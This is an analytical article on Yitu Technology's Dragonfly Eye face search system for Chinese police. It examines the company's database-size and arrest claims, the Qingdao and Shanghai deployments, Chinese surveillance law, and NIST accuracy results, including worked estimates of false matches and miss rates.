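# Dragonfly Eye: Yitu's face search system for Chinese police

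## Yitu, its police customers and the 1.8 billion photographs

Dragonfly Eye (蜻蜓眼) is software for searching photographs of faces. Yitu Technology, an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai, built it and sold it mainly to public security bureaus, the Chinese police authorities at provincial, city and county level. An officer gives the software a picture of an unknown person, and it returns the most similar faces from a store of identified photographs. In late 2017 the press reported that a search took seconds and that the store held 1.8 billion photographs, a figure that is still the best-known fact about the system but is easy to misread.

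Zhu Long, also known as Leo Zhu, founded Yitu with Lin Chenxi in 2012. Zhu had been a postdoctoral fellow at MIT's AI laboratory, where he specialised in brain science and computational photography, according to The Star's *A smooth start for Yitu founders* (2018). He returned to China with no clients and no background in the security industry. He told Ma (2018), in *Yitu's apps give security the technological edge*, that the first order came after he got three minutes with the deputy chief of a city public security bureau.

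Yitu's early police work was on vehicles. Suzhou was the first city to use its car recognition system, according to the telecoms company Huawei, which later built Yitu's software into its own products for police. Officers there searched surveillance footage for the model of a getaway car and caught the thieves in under ten minutes. Synced's *China’s Yitu Battles for Position in Huge Facial Recognition Market* (2018) dates the case to 2015. TechNode (2018) reported that, also in 2015, Yitu worked with Alibaba's cloud business on a data system for the Guizhou traffic police and put face recognition into China Merchants Bank's cash machines.

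Yitu raised $200 million in June 2018, partly from the Hong Kong arms of two Chinese banks, according to Dou's *China's AI Unicorn Yitu Tech Triples Series C Funding* (2018). It opened offices in Singapore and London that year, and Biometric Update's *Yitu wins Shanghai government contract and considers IPO on city’s new exchange* lists the Malaysian police among the platform's users. Lin told Li in *Chinese facial recognition start-up eyes global opportunities beyond public security* that public security agencies were the major source of demand. In October 2019 the US government put the company on a trade blacklist.

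### What Yitu sold, and to how many

Dragonfly Eye was two products, a face platform and a vehicle platform, both listed in 亿欧智库's *鸟瞰人工智能应用市场* (2017), a survey of the security market by a Beijing research firm. The face platform compares faces from still photographs and live video. The vehicle platform recognises makes of car, detects cloned number plates and finds a car from a picture. The survey's specification for the face platform gives a library of 1.5 billion portraits, a response within seconds, coverage of all ethnic groups, and a distance of 20 pixels between the eyes, which is a very small face. Police could use it to check identities, hunt fugitives and investigate cases. Other intended users in the same entry are border posts, banks, and businesses that want to recognise their VIPs.

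The customer figures come from Yitu. In *China's big brother*, published by the South China Morning Post in December 2017, Aldama reported more than 20 provincial public security departments and more than 150 municipal police systems. Slashdot's *Facial Recognition Algorithms -- Plus 1.8 Billion Photos -- Leads to 567 Arrests* reproduces the passage. Four months later, Synced reported "over 30 provincial" departments and the same 150 municipal ones. Mainland China has only 31 provincial-level governments. Either Yitu added about ten provinces in four months with no change in the municipal count, or one of the provincial figures is inaccurate. The lower figure is safer to use.

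Even the lower figure counts departments rather than searches, so a province trying the software in one office would count the same as one that ran every case through it. Yitu's customers could also buy from its rivals. One of them, CloudWalk, claimed deployment in more than 29 provinces, according to the South China Morning Post's *This state-backed AI unicorn has helped Chinese police arrest 10,000 criminals*. If both companies were right, nearly every province with Yitu's software also had CloudWalk's. A third company, Megvii, supplied recognition software for Skynet, the national camera network, according to Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018).

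### The terms of a face search

Face recognition software turns each face into a template, a string of numbers, and compares the templates rather than the pictures themselves. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea.

Suppose a camera still of a suspected pickpocket gives the template (0.6, 0.8). The police have three identified photographs on file: An (0.8, 0.6), Bo (0, 1) and Cui (1, 0). A common way to get a similarity score is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. An scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Bo scores 0.80 and Cui 0.60.

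The three photographs on file are called the gallery, and comparing the still with all of them is called a one-to-many search. The threshold is the score above which the software reports a match. The officer gets only An's name with the threshold at 0.9, but gets both An's and Bo's at 0.75, and at least one of them is the wrong person. An may be the wrong person at either threshold, because the pickpocket may not be on file.

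One-to-one verification is easier because it involves only one comparison, and so one chance of error. 中商产业研究院's *2019年人脸识别行业市场前景研究报告* (2019), a Chinese market report, gives the example of a hotel desk that compares a guest's face with the photograph on the guest's identity card. The report likens one-to-many search to a search engine, where the user looks through the top results and picks the one that seems right. Police in Xiamen worked this way at the main railway station. They ran video stills of suspected pickpockets through a face search, which, by Huawei's account, gave them names, identity card numbers, and the times and places where the suspects had appeared before.

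A watchlist reverses the search by comparing a stream of faces from live cameras with a small gallery of people the police want to find. Zhu demonstrated this with a watchlist of one at a Huawei conference in 2017. Using an executive's ID photograph, the software found the man in the convention hall within seconds, Lifehacker reported. Working watchlists were much bigger, and 亿欧智库 described servers that could watch for several hundred thousand faces. That is still thousands of times smaller than the collection of 1.8 billion photographs, which a watchlist search doesn't need. The full collection is useful when the police have a picture of a face they can't identify.

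### Where 1.8 billion came from

The first large figure came from Yitu, whose website in August 2017 advertised "the world’s biggest face database", with 1.5 billion faces, according to Sixth Tone's *Face Recognition Spots Wanted Suspects at Qingdao Beer Festival* (2017). Several other figures followed within eight months.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 1.5 billion | Faces in a database | Yitu's website, quoted by Sixth Tone |
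| Late 2017 | 1.4 billion | Faces in China's national databases | Lin, interviewed by Li |
| December 2017 | 1.8 billion | Photographs, 320 million of them from the borders | South China Morning Post, extract on Slashdot |
| December 2017 | At least 2 billion | People among whom the software could pick one out | Zhu, quoted by Aldama |
| April 2018 | Over 1 billion | Facial photographs in a database that the software could search in one second | Yitu researcher Wu Shuang, interviewed by Synced |

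The figures clearly don't show steady growth, but some of them can be reconciled. Subtracting the 320 million border pictures from 1.8 billion leaves 1.48 billion, which is very close to the 1.5 billion on the website. Most likely, both figures start from the same national store of identity photographs, and the December figure adds the border pictures. This is an inference from arithmetic, and Yitu may have counted differently. Lin's 1.4 billion looks like China's population, rounded.

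The 1.8 billion photographs show fewer than 1.8 billion people. China had about 1.39 billion inhabitants at the end of 2017, so if the 1.48 billion are identity photographs of Chinese citizens, some citizens must appear more than once or some of the photographs must show people who have died. The border pictures will contain far more repeats, because the authorities photograph everyone who enters or leaves. At Gongbei, the crossing between Zhuhai and Macau where customs officers used Yitu's system, Li reported 400,000 travellers a day, some of whom cross several times. Storing one picture per crossing would produce 320 million pictures in 800 days at that port alone.

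Other countries' databases also contain more pictures than people. The Swiss national database held about 1.4 million facial images from about 390,000 identification procedures in January 2024, according to the country's migration office, SEM (2024). That is between three and four images per procedure, and one person can go through several procedures. A collection of 1.8 billion photographs is also no longer unique in scale. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that US Department of Homeland Security databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

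### Whose photographs they were

Yitu advertises the world's biggest face database, but the more specific accounts suggest that the state held the photographs and Yitu sold the software to search them. Lin said his 1.4 billion faces were in China's national databases. The South China Morning Post wrote that the platform had 1.8 billion photographs "to work with", logged in the national database, and Biometric Update's *Yitu Technologies’ AI powers massive facial recognition capabilities* took this to mean a government database. 亿欧智库 lists the 1.5 billion figure among the product's technical parameters, next to its response time, where a buyer would look for the software's capacity.

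The distinction between supplying search software and owning the photographs it searches is familiar in policing. Congressional auditors told a hearing in 2019 that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including driving-licence pictures, while its own mugshot system held about 36 million. The FBI's software suppliers did not own those 640 million photographs.

After police in Qingdao used Yitu's software at the city's beer festival in August 2017, Li Peng, the head of publicity at the local police station, told Sixth Tone that only law enforcement would be able to use the millions of faces collected there and that Yitu would have no access to them. This is some evidence that the police kept the data to themselves, but it came from a press officer and covered only the pictures from one event. It does not show what Yitu's engineers could see while they installed and maintained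 such systems, or whether any police force let the company train its algorithms on police photographs. Lifehacker reported that Zhu described Dragonfly Eye as "cloud-based", but a cloud can run in a police data centre or a company's, so the description does not show whether Yitu had access either.

Most people outside China learned of the figure second-hand, and it was distorted in the retelling. Even the original article is inconsistent, with 1.8 billion "faces" logged by Yitu's algorithms in the subheading but photographs in the text. Daily Sabah's *Shanghai’s new AI surveillance instantaneously recognizes 2 million faces* (2017) called the system "Dragon Eye" and understated the size of the database a thousandfold in its headline. The article itself gives a national database of 1.3 billion and "500 million more people" who had entered the country. These add up to 1.8 billion, but the article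 counts people instead of photographs, and its border figure is over 50% higher than the original. The newspaper also presented Human Rights Watch's criticism as an attack on Dragonfly Eye, whereas Biometric Update reported that the organisation had criticised the Chinese government's use of AI for public surveillance.

CNBC made a subtler mistake. Zhu had boasted that his machines could recognise one person among at least 2 billion. *This Chinese facial recognition start-up can identify a person in seconds* (Lentino, 2019) turned this into a platform that identifies people "from a database of at least 2 billion people". Zhu was describing what the software could do, and 2 billion is well above the population of China. Any figure above 1.8 billion attached to Dragonfly Eye probably comes from his claim.

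### What the law required in 2017 and requires now

The Shanghai lawyer Liu Chunquan told Sixth Tone that China had "no mature legislation" on biometric data in 2017, and he was broadly right. The Cybersecurity Law, which came into force that June, counted biometric data as personal information and required network operators to state their purpose, collect only what was necessary and obtain consent. It had no separate rules for police galleries. The Resident Identity Card Law, which requires a photograph on every card, required the police to keep confidential what they learned from issuing and checking cards. Neither law specified when an officer could search for a face in the national photo database. Several provinces and cities had published or proposed guidelines on public cameras, and national rules had been in draft since December 2016.

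That draft took more than eight years to become law. The State Council's regulations on public security video systems took effect on 1 April 2025. They require clear signs where cameras film public places and ban cameras from hotel rooms, dormitories and changing rooms. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete whatever has served its purpose. State bodies that want footage for a case must follow the legal procedure and take no more than their duties require.

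The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued separate measures on face recognition, which took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations that use the technology must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need, and must assess the impact on people's rights beforehand. Any organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the cyberspace authorities within 30 working days. Organisations must not make face recognition the only way for people to prove who they are if another method would serve the same purpose. Face recognition equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with a sign.

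These rules restrict companies more than the police. The measures require separate consent only where consent is the legal basis for using the data, and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets state bodies process personal data without consent when their statutory duties require it. So a hotel guest can now refuse a face scan at the desk and prove their identity another way, but the police can still search the photograph the guest gave them for an identity card. Neither set of rules limits the size of a police gallery or sets how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

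## How a search led to an arrest, and what police reported

Chinese law let the police decide how to run a face search, and Yitu never published Dragonfly Eye's design. Police accounts of the system in use show part of the procedure. The rest has to come from general descriptions of such software, chiefly *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), which reports a test of 127 search algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency.

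### From stored photograph to arrest

Before anyone can search, the software has to enrol the gallery by computing and storing a template for each photograph. A later search then needs only one new template. Every developer has its own secret template format, and Grother and colleagues saw no prospect of a standard one. A police force that changes supplier therefore has to enrol all its photographs again. Yitu has not explained what its templates contain.

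Police then need a picture of the unknown person. 亿欧智库 advised that a face should measure at least 100 by 100 pixels, and that a camera could usefully cover a width of about three metres. Yitu's specification requires only 20 pixels between the eyes. People's eyes are a little under half a face-width apart, so that face would be about 45 pixels wide. Daily Sabah quoted Zhu promoting the software as working with "existing infrastructure", and older street cameras often produce faces that small. The specification doesn't give the accuracy at that size.

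The software then turns the new face into a template and compares it with the gallery. Yitu's method is unknown, but *Deep embedding for face recognition in public video surveillance* (2017), a Chinese conference paper, describes a common one. A neural network converts each face into 128 numbers, and the software measures the distance between two templates as if they were points on a map. Similar faces are a short distance apart. With the two-number templates used earlier, the distance from the pickpocket's still (0.6, 0.8) to An (0.8, 0.6) is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. Bo is 0.63 away and Cui 0.89, so the candidates rank in the same order as they did by similarity score.

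A person should then compare the two faces before the police arrest anyone. Grother and colleagues warn that people also make mistakes when comparing faces, particularly with poor pictures. They recommend high-resolution photographs from several angles, but an identity card has only one photograph, taken from the front. A low score doesn't clear a suspect, because a blurred picture of the right person can also score low.

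On Dragonfly Eye's first day on the Shanghai Metro, in January 2017, the system matched a wanted man as he entered a station and sent his photograph to a policeman, who arrested him. This comes from the South China Morning Post extract on Slashdot, which doesn't mention whether anyone checked the match before the photograph was sent.

### A ranked list or an alarm

An investigator with one picture has time to look at many candidates. The software sorts the gallery by score and returns the faces at the top. Grother and colleagues use a list of 50 as their example, but the police choose the length of the list and how much time officers spend on it. At half a minute per face, 50 candidates take 25 minutes, very little in a murder case. A list of ten takes five minutes but leaves out a culprit who ranks eleventh. The software fills the list however low the scores are, even if the culprit has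 no photograph in the gallery, so the officer has to be willing to reject every candidate.

Live cameras capture too many faces for police to check a list of candidates for each one. At the Qingdao International Beer Festival in August 2017, Yitu's software analysed 2.3 million facial images. Fifty candidates for each would have given the police 115 million pairs of faces to compare. A live system therefore returns a match only if its score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, police stop fewer people by mistake but miss more of those who are wanted.

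According to Xie (2017), in *Facial recognition IDs 25 suspects at Qingdao beer fest*, the Qingdao police set the alarm to go off at 85% similarity. This is presumably a score on the software's own scale, not an 85% chance that two pictures show the same person. About 190 alarms went off in 24 days. Six officers stood near each of the four entrances to check matches and question people, so 24 officers shared about eight alarms a day. If one face in a thousand had set off an alarm, they would have had 96 a day.

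On 12 August the software matched a man at the gate to someone on the wanted list with 98% similarity. He puzzled officers at first by giving them the details of a cousin who looked like him, according to Xie (2017), in *Facial recognition system spots 25 wanted criminals at beer festival*. After more questions he confessed that he was the man they had sought for ten years for allegedly organising prostitution. The software was right, but the cousin might have scored nearly as high.

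### What police caught in Qingdao

Qingdao is the best-documented deployment. The police put 18 cameras at the four entrances. Wang Jianshun, the local police director, told Xie that people moved slowly through the security checks there and the cameras got good pictures. Wang's branch had advised the developer and helped optimise the system, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

Reports from the time all say that police caught 25 wanted people, though these reports probably rely on the same police announcement. In December, the South China Morning Post gave the number as 22 without explaining the difference. 25 is the better figure because it came from the police within days of the festival.

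The total number of arrests is less certain. Sixth Tone counted 49: the 25 wanted people, 19 people with a history of drug addiction who tested positive for drugs, and five people with theft convictions who had stolen phones and other items at the event. Xie's first article also reported that police seized the 19 drug users. Two days later, Xie wrote in a second article that police "turned away" the 19, which would leave only 30 arrests.

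Police also sent away 32 people with records of pickpocketing, which brings the number of people they acted on to 81. There were about 190 alarms, and the reports don't explain the other 109 or so. These may have included false matches, people whom the police recognised and let in, and repeat alarms for the same person. On 5 August, for example, police persuaded four suspected pickpockets to leave, but the men thought it was a coincidence and tried another gate, where they also failed to get in. Wang claimed that 98.1% of matches were correct, but he didn't say how the police had measured this, so the figure can't show how many of the unexplained alarms were false matches.

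Of the 81 people, 56 were not on the wanted list. The system flagged them because the police had put their pictures in the database it searched. AFP's *Mug shots* (2017) reported that dozens of people with criminal records or a history of drug abuse could not get in. The reports mention no new offence by the 32 people with pickpocketing records. So the festival's cameras were used both to find fugitives and to keep people out of a public event because of their past. The second use affected more people, and more accurate software would not change that, because the police considered these matches correct.

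### The Shanghai Metro and the shorter claims

The South China Morning Post's article of December 2017 gave a result for each of six deployments.

| Place | Period | Result in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | Since June 2015 | AI resolved 500 criminal cases |
| Hangzhou, G20 summit | 2016 | Police arrested nine suspects whom algorithms had identified |
| Shanghai Metro | Three months from January 2017 | Police caught 567 suspected lawbreakers |
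| Qingdao beer festival | August 2017 | Police caught 22 wanted people |
| Xiamen city buses | Since the system's introduction, no date given | Pickpocketing fell by 30% |
| Zhejiang province | No date given | The system identified a murder victim's skull after five years |

The newspaper attributed the Suzhou, Hangzhou and Xiamen figures to Yitu, which said it got them directly from local authorities. The newspaper gave no source for the other three.

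The most quoted result is the article's report that police caught 567 suspects on the Metro in the three months after the first arrest, or about six a day. The article did not state that the software had found all of them, although readers could easily take it that way. Biometric Update did, and wrote that Dragonfly Eye "enabled the capture" of 567 suspected criminals. The article also didn't give the suspects' offences, the number of false alarms or how many people the Metro police used to catch in three months before they had the system.

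Police in Shenyang caught three wanted people in the first two weeks of a face recognition system on their subway, Sixth Tone reported. At Shanghai's rate they would have caught 88. Shanghai's network is much bigger, but the size of the gap suggests that the 567 included many people who were not fugitives. Shanghai's police could also catch many people on public transport with ordinary methods. In one month they caught over 160 suspected pickpockets on buses and the Metro, Chen reported in *Crackdown cuts pickpocketing cases*. The 567 arrests average 189 a month, for all offences. Chen's article is undated, but a caption dated 9 April and an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar place it in April 2019.

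Suzhou's 500 cases amount to about 17 a month over two and a half years. Police there also used Yitu's car recognition, so some of the cases probably depended on recognizing a vehicle rather than a face. Intellifusion, a Shenzhen rival, also supplied Hangzhou. Its company profile lists the core security zone around the city's West Lake among its work for the same summit. Intellifusion claims to have helped police solve more than 5,000 cases since 2015, and counts Shanghai, Hangzhou and Qingdao among the cities with its system. Both companies could have claimed credit for the same change in crime in any of those cities.

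The Zhejiang skull case must have involved an investigator's search rather than a live alarm. Face-comparison software is of little use on a bare skull, so a forensic artist probably reconstructed the victim's face first, and the search used a picture of the reconstruction. If so, the artist deserves part of the credit.

### Gongbei port and Malaysia

Li reported that fewer than a dozen customs officers at Gongbei, on the Macau border, had to pick out the smugglers and tax dodgers among each day's travellers. Cameras captured every traveller, and the system matched the faces with national databases. It also flagged anyone who crossed to Macau and back several times in a day, because smugglers often do. The software can do this without a watchlist, since it only has to recognise that the same face has come through again. Commuters and shop suppliers might cross that often too, so a flag gave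 an officer reason to look more closely but was not proof of smuggling. Li gave no count of seizures or arrests.

Yitu's Malaysian customer was Auxiliary Force Sdn Bhd, a private company linked to the Malaysian police cooperative. The company supplies guards to businesses that have permission for their own auxiliary police, and is smaller than the phrase "police in Malaysia" suggests. Azmi (2018), in *Face forward*, reported that the project came with 67 body-worn cameras and could also use CCTV at the force's outposts. The Royal Malaysia Police supplied the database of persons of interest.

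The cameras were offline and could not identify anyone on the spot, according to *Malaysian Auxiliary Police Adopts Facial Recognition Body Cameras*, which said live recognition was planned for later versions. But Li wrote in *Malaysian police wear Chinese start-up's AI camera to identify suspected criminals* that officers could "promptly" match pictures with the police database. The accounts could both be true if officers uploaded their footage after a patrol, but that would be an investigative search and would not warn officers on patrol that a wanted person was in front of them. None of these reports describes an arrest.

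### The claim that crime fell

Daily Sabah reported that Zhu also claimed a marked drop in crime in the places that used the system. This is a much bigger claim than a count of arrests, and the support for it is much weaker. The December article had one figure, the 30% fall in pickpocketing on Xiamen's buses. It didn't give the number of thefts, the periods compared, or the trend in a similar city without the software. Pickpockets who knew about the cameras could also have moved elsewhere.

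Such a fall can have other causes. In Shanghai, pickpocketing on buses and at Metro stations fell by 40% in the first quarter of 2019 compared with a year earlier. The head of the city's anti-pickpocketing squad told Chen that plainclothes officers had stepped up patrols at the worst stations, that bus cases had dropped a lot, and that more and more people were taking the Metro. Fewer bus passengers would mean fewer people to steal from on buses, with or without face recognition.

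These figures date from two years after Dragonfly Eye reached the Metro, so they can't explain what happened in 2017. But the police credited patrols with a fall larger than Xiamen's. If the system was still running, it was presumably running in both quarters the police compared, so its arrival can't account for the difference. Burglary in Shanghai also fell by more than 40% in the same quarter, and cameras in Metro stations are unlikely to have done much about burglars, half of whom got in through unlocked doors or open windows.

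Figures from Hongkou, a district of Shanghai, are a closer match in time. Pickpocketing there fell by 56% in the first nine months of what was probably 2017, and Shine's *Police in Hongkou winning the battle against pickpockets* reported that the police had put more officers on the streets. Gong Daoan, the director of Shanghai's public security bureau, said in November 2017 that criminal cases across the city were also down, by 16.6% on the year before, according to a Shanghai government news page.

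Gong gave technology much of the credit, and so did the city government two years later. By September 2019 criminal cases were down 37.2% and thefts 54.2% on the same period of 2018, and 新民网 (2019) reported these falls as results of the "smart policing" programme that Shanghai had begun in September 2017. But the programme covered far more than one company's face search, and it started eight months after Dragonfly Eye began on the Metro. Shine's *Metro pickpocketing cases down 70%* reports that in another year, when Metro pickpocketing fell by that amount, the police had stepped up patrols and given a team of 100 officers "smart" helmets that could identify fugitives. Face recognition may well have helped, but nobody could tell how much, because the extra patrols and the helmets came at the same time.

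Police elsewhere still make the same argument. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in Croydon, in south London, fell by 10.5% during a six-month trial of fixed cameras, again compared only with the year before. A better test would be to switch the cameras on at some stations or bus routes before others, keep patrols unchanged, and compare the number of thefts at each.

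## How far the accuracy and scale claims hold

The police figures count arrests, but they don't show how many wanted people walked past the cameras or how often the software picked out the wrong person, so they can't be used to test Yitu's accuracy claims. Zhu told Aldama in 2017 that Yitu's machines could recognise one person among at least 2 billion in seconds. He also said that they did better than customs officials and had improved a thousandfold in two years.

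The best evidence on these claims comes from NIST, which tested Yitu's algorithms in 2017 and 2018. Yitu submitted prototypes from its laboratory, and NIST ran them without seeing how they worked. The results show what Yitu's researchers could do at the time, but the version police in Suzhou or Shanghai had installed may have been older and less accurate.

### Two kinds of error

A search can return the wrong person or miss the right one. Grother and colleagues measure these two errors on separate sets of searches.

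The false positive identification rate comes from searches for people who have no photograph in the gallery. The right result is an empty list, so any face above the threshold is an error:

False positive identification rate = searches that return at least one match ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery

The miss rate comes from searches for people who do have a photograph there:

Miss rate = searches that fail to return the right person ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

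Whether a search counts as a failure depends on how police use the software. When an investigator reviews a ranked list, the search fails if the right person is not at the top or, by a looser standard, not among the first 50. For a live alarm, the right person must also score above a threshold. The same software can therefore have a tiny miss rate on ranked lists and a large one on alarms, and companies can advertise either rate.

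Tests of one-to-one verification use a false match rate, f, which is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. If the software compares a face with each of N photographs, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in a million, that is about 0.1% for a gallery of 1,000 and 9.5% for a gallery of 100,000. As long as the chance is small, doubling the gallery roughly doubles it. A larger gallery doesn't change the miss rate at a fixed threshold, because the score between two photographs of a suspect doesn't depend on who else is on file.

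### Yitu's results in the American tests

Yitu came first in NIST's verification test in June 2017. Some press reports give its score as 95.5% and others as 99.5%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test* put Yitu two points ahead of its rival Vocord, which scored 93.5%. With the threshold set to allow one false match in ten million comparisons, Yitu's software failed to match 4.5% of the pairs that showed the same person. NIST kept updating its draft *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) as new algorithms came in, so a first place could be short-lived.

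Yitu did better the next year. On visa photographs, its leading algorithm missed 0.4% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *YITU holds on to place atop NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*. Zhu's boast about customs officials is most plausible here, since comparing a traveller with a photograph is part of a border officer's job. But NIST's rankings can't confirm it, because they compare algorithms with each other, not with officers. The boast also doesn't cover searching a large gallery, which no officer could do by eye.

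The hardest test for Yitu was a 2017 contest run for IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. In *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, Grother, Ngan and colleagues (2017) describe searching a gallery of 691,282 portraits for faces taken from surveillance-style video. The people in the video were not posing for the camera, and some were filmed on an aircraft boarding ramp. Yitu won $25,000 for the most accurate search, but at a false positive identification rate of 0.001 it still missed 20.4% of the people who were in the gallery.

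NTechLab, a Russian company, ranked the right person first more often than Yitu did, but often with a score too low to pass the threshold. So Yitu was better for alarms and NTechLab for investigations, which a buyer could not have learned just from knowing who won the accuracy prize.

By June 2018 Yitu had a much better algorithm, Yitu-2. On the same video faces, at a looser false positive identification rate of 0.01, its miss rate was 5.5%, down from 13.3% in the contest. When returning ranked lists, Yitu-2 failed to put the right person first in only 1.9% of searches.

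Yitu-2 also did well on mugshots. Grother and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.6% in a gallery of 1.6 million and 12.4% in one of 12 million, both at a false positive identification rate of 0.001. The 1.6% comes from a repeat of a 2013 test with easier photographs. On the newer photographs Yitu-2 missed 2.0% in a gallery of 1.6 million, so the fair comparison is 2.0% with 12.4%, a sixfold rise.

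Ranked lists lost little accuracy. In the gallery of 12 million, Yitu-2 failed to rank the right person first in 0.55% of searches and left them out of the top 50 in 0.37%. Yitu researcher Wu Shuang told the press that the machine could recognise everyone "almost error-free on a scale of ten million samples", according to China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition*. That was a fair description of ranked lists made from good photographs, but it was wrong for alarms, where the software missed one person in eight.

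Yitu soon lost its lead in NIST's search test. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports on algorithms that companies submitted about four months after Yitu-2. At the same setting and with 12 million people, the Japanese company NEC cut its miss rate from 20.0% to 5.8%, while Yitu's fell only to 11.1%. Because accuracy improved so quickly, the 2018 figures are useful for judging what Yitu said at the time but are a poor guide to software on sale today.

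### The thousandfold improvement

Zhu claimed a thousandfold gain, but his company, Yitu Technology, said in a press release on the 2017 test that accuracy had increased "ten thousand times".

Neither figure can refer to misses. When Grother and colleagues repeated their 2013 test in 2018, the best software failed to rank the right person first about a twentieth as often as the best in 2013. At a false positive identification rate of 0.001, the best miss rate fell sixfold, from 9.7% to Yitu-2's 1.6%.

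Zhu may have meant false matches, which are easier to reduce by a huge multiple. A slightly higher threshold can remove most false matches and lose few true ones. When Yitu-2 searched a gallery of 1.6 million, cutting the false positive identification rate a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, raised the miss rate only from 0.6% to 2.0%. If an older algorithm had a false match rate of one in 10,000 and a newer one reached one in ten million with the same misses, a company could truthfully call that a thousandfold improvement. Police would see a much smaller change in how many suspects the software found.

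### A search of 1.8 billion photographs

The speed claim is believable. In NIST's 2018 test, Yitu-2 took about 5.4 seconds to search 1.6 million photographs on one processor core. The police collection of 1.8 billion is 1,125 times larger, so one core would need about 1.7 hours if search time grows in proportion. Two thousand cores sharing the work would need about three seconds. The face templates, at 4,138 bytes each, would take up 7.4 terabytes. A large police data centre could provide that much processing power and storage.

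Accuracy is the harder part. A search of 1.8 billion photographs would return about 1,800 lookalikes at one false match per million comparisons, the setting for Yitu's 2018 visa result, and 180 at one per ten million, the setting for its 2017 score. Averaging one lookalike per search would require a false match rate of about 5.6 in ten billion, and even then 63% of searches for someone not on file would return at least one wrong person.

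These calculations assume that the software compares the face with every photograph, that each comparison has the same risk of error, and that the police keep the threshold from the verification test. The last assumption is unfair to Yitu, because nobody would search a national database with a threshold meant for comparing two photographs.

NIST's search results give a better estimate. A false positive identification rate of 0.001 in a gallery of 1.6 million implies about one false match in 1.6 billion comparisons. At the same threshold, a search of 1.8 billion photographs would return 1.1 false matches on average, and the miss rate would not change. The table repeats this calculation for each gallery NIST used with Yitu-2.

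| People in NIST's gallery | Yitu-2's miss rate | Average lookalikes in 1.8 billion photographs at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 1.56% | 2.8 |
| 1.6 million | 2.04% | 1.1 |
| 3 million | 2.58% | 0.6 |
| 6 million | 3.82% | 0.3 |
| 12 million | 12.41% | 0.15 |

On these figures, Zhu's claim was optimistic but not absurd. With clear frontal photographs, Yitu's mid-2018 software might have searched the whole collection, returned one or two lookalikes per search and missed about 2% of the people on file. The two algorithms Yitu submitted in February 2018, two months after Aldama's article, missed 4.7% and 5.0% at the setting that gives an average of 1.1 lookalikes per search.

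The estimate is worse for the pictures police usually have. At the setting Yitu used to win the IARPA prize, a search of 1.8 billion photographs for a face from surveillance video would return two to three lookalikes on average and miss one person in five.

Searches are also less accurate when the photograph on file is old, and a Chinese identity card can be valid for 20 years. NIST found that the miss rate of a later algorithm, Yitu-4, rose from 1.2% when the two pictures were taken up to two years apart to 20.1% when they were taken 14 to 18 years apart. The test used a gallery of about three million and a false positive identification rate of 0.001.

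The make-up of the gallery also affects accuracy. NIST's mugshots covered a small part of the American population, while a national store of identity photographs contains nearly everyone's brothers, sisters and cousins. Grother and colleagues searched for people who were not in the gallery but whose identical twin was, and Yitu-2 ranked the twin first every time. They also note that people of the same national origin look more alike than people picked at random. A Chinese gallery would therefore probably produce more lookalikes than the table suggests.

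However, Grother and colleagues examined 330 supposed false positives from each of two algorithms and found that about 46% were correct matches, because the same person was on file under two identities. Excluding these matches would roughly halve the number of false positives.

### What police can do about lookalikes

Police can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the software then misses more true ones. To keep false positives to one search in a thousand in a collection of 1.8 billion, the software could make only one false match in about 1.8 trillion comparisons. NEC's best algorithm reached about one in 10 billion in NIST's test. Beyond that point its misses rose steeply, because true matches between poor or old photographs scored no higher than pairs of twins or strangers who looked alike. In 2018, therefore, no threshold would have let software identify one person among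 1.8 billion reliably enough for police to act without checking.

The police can also search fewer photographs. If they know that a suspect lives in a province with 50 million photographs on file, the 1,800 lookalikes drop to 50, but the search could miss him if he comes from somewhere else. Filtering by age or sex probably removes a smaller share of lookalikes than of photographs, because a person's lookalikes are mostly of the same sex and a similar age. Removing all the women from a search for a man would halve the gallery but leave most of the faces that could be mistaken for his.

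A person can check the results, but the faces that pass a strict threshold are the ones people find hardest to tell apart. When Grother and colleagues reviewed their false positives, they were confident in only about 20% of pairs that the two photographs showed different people. They could not decide on another 33%, which might have been the same person, twins or lookalikes. An officer who wants an arrest may be quicker to decide, so the police also need evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as where the suspect was at the time.

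### False alarms at gates and stations

Live cameras use much smaller galleries but make many more searches. The Qingdao beer festival produced 2.3 million facial images. If the system ran a separate search for each image and almost nobody at the festival was on the watchlist, a false positive identification rate of 0.001 would have given the police about 2,300 false alarms. Several images of the same visitor would tend to produce the same error, so fewer than 2,300 people might have been stopped.

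The police actually had about 190 alarms in total. Even if every one had been false, the false alarm rate would have been about one in 12,000 images. A small watchlist could explain such a low rate. At the threshold where Yitu-2 had a false positive identification rate of 0.001 with 1.6 million people, a watchlist of 10,000 would reduce the rate to about one in 160,000, or about 14 false alarms in the whole festival. If 98.1% of matches were correct, as the police claim, about four were false. That is possible with a smaller watchlist or a stricter threshold.

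In 2017 Yitu itself promoted a far lower success rate for station alarms, one in three. If success meant that the software identified the right person, two in three alarms were for the wrong person.

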